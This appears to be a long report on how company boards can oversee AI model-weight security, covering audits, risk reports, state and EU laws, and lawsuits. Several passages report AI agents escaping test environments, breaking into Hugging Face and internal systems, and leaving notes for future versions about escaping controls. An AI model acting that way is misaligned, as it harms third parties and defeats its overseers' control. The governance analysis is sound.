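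The case against a separate security committee is that it adds another stage at which information can get lost, and directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to security. For an ordinary software company, the audit committee is probably good enough. The case for a separate committee is much stronger at a frontier developer, because it cannot undo a theft of its weights.

Touhill and his co-authors also advise companies to assess AI risk in economic terms. This makes it easier to compare security spending with other spending, but it can mislead a board about the risk of weight theft, because a calculation of the company's own losses would leave out most of the harm to the public.

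### Internal audit

Directors on any committee depend heavily on what managers tell them. The usual remedy is internal audit, in which employees, or sometimes an outside firm, check whether the company's controls work and report to the board, usually through the audit committee. Internal auditors do not run the controls, so they are not evaluating their own work.

Suppose a security chief tells directors that 40 people can copy the company's model weights. An internal auditor would take the access list directly from the computer systems and compare it with personnel records. The auditor might find that the true figure is 52, because 12 contractors kept their access after their projects ended. The chief's figure could be an honest mistake if staff counted employees and forgot contractors.

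In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, argued that internal auditors could find risk controls that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Developers might also gain a reputation for responsibility. Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, so the first to create one would get most of the good publicity.

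Schuett left open how a developer should set up an internal audit function and what its auditors would do from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses these questions, including how much technical information auditors need, whether to use employees or outsiders, and how often to audit. Outsiders may be more independent, but each additional person who learns where the defenses are weak could reveal it. Frequent audits keep the findings current but take up engineers' time. According to the paper, internal audit could also help companies meet their commitments under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

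Like most large listed companies, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have internal audit departments, which their audit committees oversee. Schuett could still be right, because a department that audits accounts and ordinary computer systems may never look at how an AI team protects its weights. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal audit, while Nasdaq does not. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly described an internal audit function that covers model security.

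Internal audit seems to be one of the cheaper improvements a board can make. It would not stop a theft, and auditors without the right technical skills could falsely reassure directors. But it would let directors send someone to check a figure they doubted.

### What Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews examined

Some developers also publish risk assessments and let outsiders review them. The fullest recent example is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers February to July. The report assesses the chance that Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, by speeding up research or by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not rate the risk of weight theft separately. It treats weight security as one of the safeguards against these dangers and describes it in an appendix.

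The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network, approval by two people for access to weights, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed the caveats from the public version, and readers cannot tell which controls they apply to. Keeping such details from thieves is reasonable, but it means only people with the full version, who ought to include the directors, can judge how strong the controls are.

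Anthropic also disclosed failures in its own processes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology requests were off for contractors who rate its models' answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges and about 50,000 people, who had been vetted only by their own employers. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so a director looking at a chart of blocked requests would have seen nothing alarming for eleven months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

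The gap was still open when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February. Anthropic now admits that it had not considered these contractor platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It has raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The change is small, but it shows that directors learn little from a rating unless they also know what it leaves out.

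The second failure was the contractors' theft of an API key in April 2026. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the theft, but it learned from an outside tip, after about two weeks of exposure. A board that heard only about the 90 minutes would have thought the company's defenses were much better than they were.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was grateful for the disclosures, many of which he thought Anthropic did not have to make. That seems right, and it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is worse run than developers that publish less, though the disclosures are the company's own account of itself.

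METR, which also examined the Hugging Face intrusion, has reviewed parts of these reports. In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

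The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less convinced by the evidence that the models were well aligned or that the safeguards would hold. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A director would want to know this, since a risk that is low because of limited capabilities could rise with the next model.

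METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the matching section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

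Anthropic described its controls and METR read the description, so neither the August report nor the October review tested weight security. The November review was about automated research. A METR employee did test a different defense, spending three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A board has to hire people to try to steal the weights if it wants to know whether thieves could take them.

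Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems missed a set of test records. Staff found these records in August while collecting files for METR. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of about 481 million records, which found no other cases as serious.

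### Staff who report concerns

After a security failure, outsiders soon want to know whether anyone had warned the company. Members of Congress asked Anthropic this after intrusions by its models, and a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists it among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. Directors are better placed to ask before a failure, provided that employees have a safe way to reach them.

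US whistleblower law gives employees only patchy protection:

- Audit committees of listed companies must have a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' complaints about accounting and auditing. The rule does not mention security.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or violations of securities rules. An engineer who reports weak defenses would probably need to argue that the company had misled investors about them.
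- The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it can pay them a reward. This can help at private companies too, but complaining only to one's manager is not enough.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest fit. It protects employees who work on severe AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

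The California act also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board without passing through every layer of management. But the protection does not extend to all staff, and an engineer who maintains ordinary office software might fall outside it. The act also does not list outside safety researchers among the people to whom an employee can report.

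That last limit matters in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not publicly described what the researchers shared.

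The researchers believe OpenAI used this as a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact there. He wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he thinks these warnings were the real reason. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would now fear losing their jobs if they raised concerns.

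The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers might have broken a rule about sharing information while trying in good faith to help outside reviewers. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce such rules, even against people with good motives. But Mowshowitz, who sides with the researchers, has a point that the dismissals will discourage others from speaking, whatever the reason for them. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation and agrees with the researchers' recommendations.

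The three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed a letter to its Safety and Security Committee on October 8, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), so the directors on that committee cannot easily claim they were not told. The directors could hire an outside lawyer to examine the evidence and report to them instead of to management. It is not publicly known whether they have done so.

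Staff need a safe way to take part in an inquiry of this kind. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that the investigation OpenAI's board commissioned after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 reportedly gave employees no way to share information confidentially. Some employees go public instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October 2026 and called for a change of culture at AI companies, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

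### A one-page report on weight security

Directors do not need hundreds of pages every quarter. The example below uses an imaginary developer and invented figures. The board set the limits in advance, so management cannot decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can copy weights with a second person's approval | 31 | 46 | 35 |
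| People or programs that can copy weights alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud suppliers that have not said how many of their staff could copy weights | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Serious flaws past their deadline for repair | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Age of the oldest overdue flaw | 40 days | 112 days | 45 days |
| Test intrusions that reached the weights | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Longest time before staff detected a test intrusion | 14 hours | 52 hours | 24 hours |
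| Longest time from detection to cutting off access | 3 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| AI agents' activity on weight servers that monitors cover | 85% | 83% | 100% |

Directors should worry most about the detection time. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the network lets no more than 50 gigabytes an hour leave the servers. A thief would then need at least 40 hours to copy everything. In one of this quarter's tests, staff noticed the intruder after 9 hours and cut off access 2 hours later. By then, a real thief could have taken at most 550 gigabytes, just over a quarter of the weights.

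In the other test, the intruder reached the weights almost at once through a contractor's account, and nobody noticed for 52 hours. A real thief could have finished copying them in 40 hours, 12 hours before anyone noticed. The page gives the longest detection time because the average for the two tests, 30.5 hours, is below 40 and looks tolerable. A director should ask for a lower limit on outgoing data immediately and a repeat of the failed test within weeks.

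A person or program that can copy the weights without the required approval of two people is also a reason to act before the next meeting. Management should remove that access the same day, then find out who granted it and whether anyone used it. The rise from 31 to 46 people is less urgent and may have an innocent explanation, such as a new data center, but directors should still ask why the number passed the limit without anyone telling them.

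How soon the overdue flaws are fixed depends on money and priorities. If the security chief says that engineers were busy with a product launch, the board has to decide whether to delay the next launch or accept the risk, and the minutes should record its choice. The cloud supplier has not provided its figure for two quarters, so a director could reasonably insist on one before the company puts another model on that supplier's machines.

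The time to cut off access is the only figure within its limit, and it has improved. This should give directors little reassurance, because cutting off access quickly doesn't help once a thief has taken the file. Directors should also be wary of a page where every figure looks good. They can ask when someone outside the security team last checked the numbers, and whether the monitors were switched on.

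## Security laws for AI developers and the authorities that enforce them

A developer can mostly choose which security figures its board sees, but the law does impose some duties. California, New York and the European Union each require the largest developers to address the protection of their weights, and all three penalize the company rather than its directors. Another EU directive, NIS2, can make directors liable but only partly covers AI developers. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, US state authorities have relied mainly on general laws that are much older than AI.

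### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes by outsiders or insiders. But the act sets no minimum level of security. A developer that promised RAND's level 4 and reached only level 3 would break the law, even though one that promised level 2 and delivered it would comply. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Directors who approve a framework should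 therefore read it as both a security plan and a list of promises the state can fine the company for breaking.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads it the same way. If a thief copies a model and uses it quietly for years, the developer has nothing to report. Even if someone used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer could report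 it only after learning that its model was involved, which the attacker has good reason to hide.

Another category, harm from a catastrophic risk, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so it would rarely apply sooner. The act's whistleblower rules define an incident more broadly, including theft of weights that causes loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but does not require the company to report anything.

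One kind of incident is reportable even if no one is injured. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face intrusion, which might seem close to this kind of incident, fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules, as did similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its own intrusion.

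In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's life. Its definition of a serious incident would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but apparently not the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the information taken would belong to OpenAI and not to a third party.

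California does not appear to have amended the act's definition of an incident in 2026. By the September 30 deadline, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. Two of the new laws deal with independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a public registry of auditors and a framework for checking AI systems against state law. These measures could eventually give boards better outside evidence, although CBS News mentions no specific requirement to test weight security.

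Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply to the developer, and the act has no separate penalty for directors, even though it requires companies to pass staff warnings on to them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it, and their early 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53. Both laws use the same thresholds for revenue and computing power and require developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of model weights.

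New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the company pays, and the act creates no liability for directors.

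The version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was considerably tougher on theft. It would have required developers to report stolen weights whenever the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, and it set fines of up to $30 million. The amended act instead follows California's definition. Matching state laws are easier for companies, but New York dropped the provision most likely to reveal a theft before it hurt anyone.

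### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of such models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the act does not define "adequate". This requirement goes further than SB 53 because a developer can violate it through inadequate security even if it made no security promises.

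Developers must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. On that definition alone, a theft of model weights that led to no known harm of this kind would probably not count.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering it. Companies that sign the code agree to:

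- name the kinds of attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing;
- protect weights with measures such as encryption, limits on access and independent security reviews;
- send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and the code gives the copying of weights out of the company as an example.

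A developer's lawyers could still argue that a silent theft is not reportable, since the code takes its basic definition of a serious incident from the act. Relying on this argument would be risky because the code explicitly mentions stolen weights.

The code also calls for signatories to make a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how the company manages systemic risk. A European regulator could therefore ask which directors had this responsibility and what they received from management, though the code sets no personal penalties for directors.

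Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it complies.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company is liable for the fine. No developer is publicly known to have been fined under the act for failing to protect model weights.

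### NIS2 and the liability of directors

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on the cybersecurity of important businesses and services. Article 20 requires a company's management body, usually its board, to approve and oversee the company's security measures and to take cybersecurity training. Member states must make sure that these bodies "can be held liable" if the company breaks the directive's rules on managing security risks. At the most important companies, authorities can also, as a last resort, seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who leaves serious failings uncorrected.

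Of these laws, this directive comes closest to making directors directly liable, but its force is limited. It takes effect through national laws, many of which came late, and each country decides what liability means. In Germany, managers who neglect these duties must compensate their own company under ordinary company law, but an outsider harmed by a stolen model gets no new right to sue them.

NIS2 does not list AI developers among the sectors it covers, so it is uncertain how far the directive applies to them. It does list cloud computing, data centers, search engines and social networks, so it covers parts of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic might count as cloud providers, since customers use their models remotely and on demand. But the directive defines cloud services as access to a shared pool of computing resources, and someone who pays for a chatbot's answers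 is not obviously buying such access.

Even when a security law covers a developer, the directors it applies to may be those of a European subsidiary. The people who decide how to protect the weights usually sit on the parent company's board in the United States.

A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider or one of several other types of digital business is significant if it has led, or could lead, to the loss of the company's trade secrets, which would almost certainly include closed model weights.

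### A silent theft under each law

Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover sells a closed model in the US and Europe and has signed the European code. In February 2027 its staff discover that someone copied the model's weights three months earlier. Nobody knows who did it, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has been hurt.

| Law | Must the developer report the theft? | Can authorities punish weak security anyway? | Highest fine | Are directors liable? |
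|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, unless death or injury follows | Yes, if the developer broke its own framework or misled people about it | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | No, unless death or injury follows | Yes, if the developer broke its own framework or misled people about it after the act took effect | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not under the act alone | Yes, if protection was not "adequate" | €600 million | No |
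| EU code of practice | Probably yes, within 5 days | Only through the AI Act | None of its own | No |
| NIS2, if it covers the developer | Yes, with a first warning within 24 hours | Yes | €400 million or more at the most important companies | Possibly, under national law |

The company could thus tell EU authorities within five days without telling state authorities in California or New York. If it were listed on a stock exchange, it might also have to tell investors.

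The possible fines differ even more in size. A €600 million fine is large enough to justify a big security budget on financial grounds alone, whereas $1 million is less than many developers pay a single senior engineer. The European figure is a maximum, however, and the Commission would have to show that the developer was at least negligent. A sensible board would give more weight to the European rules for now, without assuming that a fine near the maximum was likely.

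### Investigations after the Hugging Face intrusion

State authorities made their first formal move at the start of August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman and told OpenAI to keep all material about the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). This included any notes that the AI agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

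The letter also called on OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing and to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the states thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter cannot force a company to stop testing. Its main legal effect is on evidence, since a judge is likely to treat a company severely if it destroys records after such a notice. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so at least one board member received the warning directly.

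Alabama opened its own investigation. In September, members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee also sent Altman questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Congress can demand documents and make executives testify in public, but it cannot fine a company or remove a director.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can obtain an order that lasts for many years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC has taken an interest in more than one AI developer. WDOV's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in October that federal subpoenas had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic to gather evidence for possible litigation.

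Of these authorities, the FTC has perhaps the most relevant record of holding an individual responsible for poor security. After hackers took data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC issued a 2023 order that bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. For ten years, he must set up a security program at any sizable consumer business he runs. The FTC acted against him because he had failed, as an executive, to put proper security in place, so it would find it much harder to take such action against an outside director who only attends board meetings.

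Delaware joined in by early November, sending OpenAI an investigative subpoena a year after approving the company's restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). That approval came with safety conditions, which give Delaware grounds to ask about OpenAI's governance that most other states lack.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation and then, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face intrusion. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he argued that developers are legally responsible for keeping their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing.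 He sued OpenAI on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two companies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It makes two claims, neither under SB 53.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.

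California's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

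Much of the complaint concerns incidents other than the Hugging Face hack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of these were successful attacks on outsiders. In one that the complaint describes, agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. In another, on September 20, an agent escaped its test environment after OpenAI had strengthened security. Staff systems detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

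That last episode may be the most worrying for OpenAI's directors, who by then knew about the July intrusion and had a committee overseeing the response. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but the company's ability to stop a run after an alarm had not improved enough.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that the company withheld details about the full range of incidents it knew of.

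The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money and give up any profits from the misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But judges can count violations in other ways. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual communications and made Johnson & Johnson pay about $302 million. If the state can show that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public, the penalties could depend far more on how many times OpenAI made them than on the number of escapes.

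No director or executive is a defendant. The complaint's introduction blames an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, without singling out board members. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, called "Does", but this is a common way to leave room for adding people or companies later and doesn't indicate that Bonta plans to sue directors. State officials can name individuals, as the Florida Attorney General did in June 2026 when suing both OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, in a case unrelated to the intrusion.

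OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. He cited OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards as examples of that effort, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

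OpenAI has a point about its competitors, several of which have disclosed similar escapes, but that is a better reason to investigate them than to drop the case. It also does not rebut the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. The nuisance claim looks less certain, because OpenAI can argue that break-ins at particular organizations did not harm the community as a whole. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

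Four days before Attorney General Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a broader suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups want a court order, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

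Both lawsuits concern models that escaped, but the same law could also apply to the theft of model weights. If a developer told the public that its weights were safe from criminal groups while knowing they were not, an attorney general could call the statement deceptive even if no theft had injured anyone. Boards should therefore check the security claims in blog posts and sales material as carefully as those in the official framework.

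### Bills in Congress

No general federal law requires AI developers to protect their weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have put export controls on the most powerful closed weights, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, as happened to Hugging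 Face.

### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

A common objection to penalties is that they discourage companies from disclosing security failures. By looking hard for failures and reporting them, a developer gives regulators evidence to use against it, which it could avoid by never looking. OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection. The company told Bonta's office about more than 80 incidents, and he then cited the figure in his complaint and press statement, which lawyers at other developers will have noticed. The problem could be especially bad for theft of weights, which is easy to keep secret.

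But companies also keep quiet about failures when there is no penalty. OpenAI did not tell the public about its 2023 intrusion for more than a year, although none of these AI laws was in force then. Even without fines, companies would have reason to hide failures to avoid bad publicity, worried customers and lost investment. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was sued because of the 80 incidents, since Bonta also complains at length about what the company would not tell him.

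The law should punish concealing a security failure more heavily than the failure itself. NIS2 does this in part, by providing that the mere act of reporting an incident must not increase a company's liability. A 2022 US law on attacks against critical infrastructure goes further and generally bars authorities from bringing an enforcement case based solely on a company's required report. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, which protects the company's secrets and reputation, but it gives no similar protection against enforcement. Its maximum penalty is also the same, $1 million, for hiding an incident as for breaking a promise in the company's framework, so a company that has broken a promise may see little reason not to hide an incident.

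Individuals face more legal risk from concealing a breach than from the breach itself. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of crimes for hiding a hack from the FTC while it was investigating the company's security. He received three years' probation, but would very probably have faced no charges if he had reported the hack.

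## When directors are liable for failing to oversee security

Sullivan went on trial for hiding a hack. Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company's security, even if the directors hid nothing. In Delaware such a claim succeeds only if the directors acted in bad faith, and no known Delaware judgment has made directors pay for failing to prevent a hack.

### Two ways to breach the oversight duty

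A shareholder who says that directors breached their oversight duty can allege that the board never tried to set up a system for reporting central legal risks to it (a no-system claim), or that the directors knowingly disregarded warnings they received through such a system (an ignored-warnings claim). Many complaints allege both.

Both claims require bad faith, because the Delaware Supreme Court treats oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, and a careless director is not necessarily disloyal. Exculpation clauses also protect careless directors from damages. In a 2026 case about Boeing, Justice Morgan Zurn wrote that even gross negligence is not enough for liability, although Delaware judges define it as close to recklessness. The directors must know that they are not doing their duty.

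An ignored-warnings claim requires that directors actually knew of a problem. In *Marchner v. Riley* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected the argument that directors "should have" spotted one. (Vice chancellors are judges of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware company disputes.) No-system claims usually involve no warning. Judges instead infer bad faith from how complete the failure was, because directors who never try to learn about a danger central to their business can hardly believe that they are supervising it.

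### How the rule developed

The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Allen approved a settlement that brought the company no money.

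Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out the two claims in their present form. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court ruled for the directors because the staff's failure did not prove that the board had failed. The bank had a compliance program, and the directors had received reports from it.

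For more than a decade afterwards, boards faced little risk of liability as long as their company had some kind of compliance program. *Marchand v. Barnhill* changed this in 2019. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream had killed three people in 2015, and a shareholder sued the company's directors and officers. The Supreme Court called food safety the company's "most central" safety and legal compliance issue (quoted in Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*). Yet according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

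Blue Bell replied that its plants had been following food regulations and that government inspectors visited them. The court found this insufficient because managers can run a compliance program without the board hearing about it. Directors must try to set up a system that keeps the board itself informed. An AI developer could not answer a claim that its board lacked such a system just by showing that it had a large security team.

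In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, over sexual harassment there, including some he allegedly committed himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious ones upward, but that, like directors, they are liable only if they act in bad faith. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to improve the company's culture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

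A developer's security chief would normally owe this duty. If the chief knew that contractors could copy the model weights, in breach of the company's legal obligations, and deliberately kept this from the board, the chief could be liable even though the directors, who knew nothing, were not.

### Marriott and SolarWinds

Delaware judges have applied these rules to two large hacks, and the directors won both times.

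Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014 and stayed there for two years after the purchase. The breach exposed personal information of up to 500 million guests. Marriott's board got regular reports on cybersecurity. In 2017 it heard about deficiencies in Starwood's security controls, according to Hogan Lovells' *Firemen’s Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson*. Marriott found malicious software in September 2018, learned in November that the hackers had reached guests' information, and told the public 11 days later.

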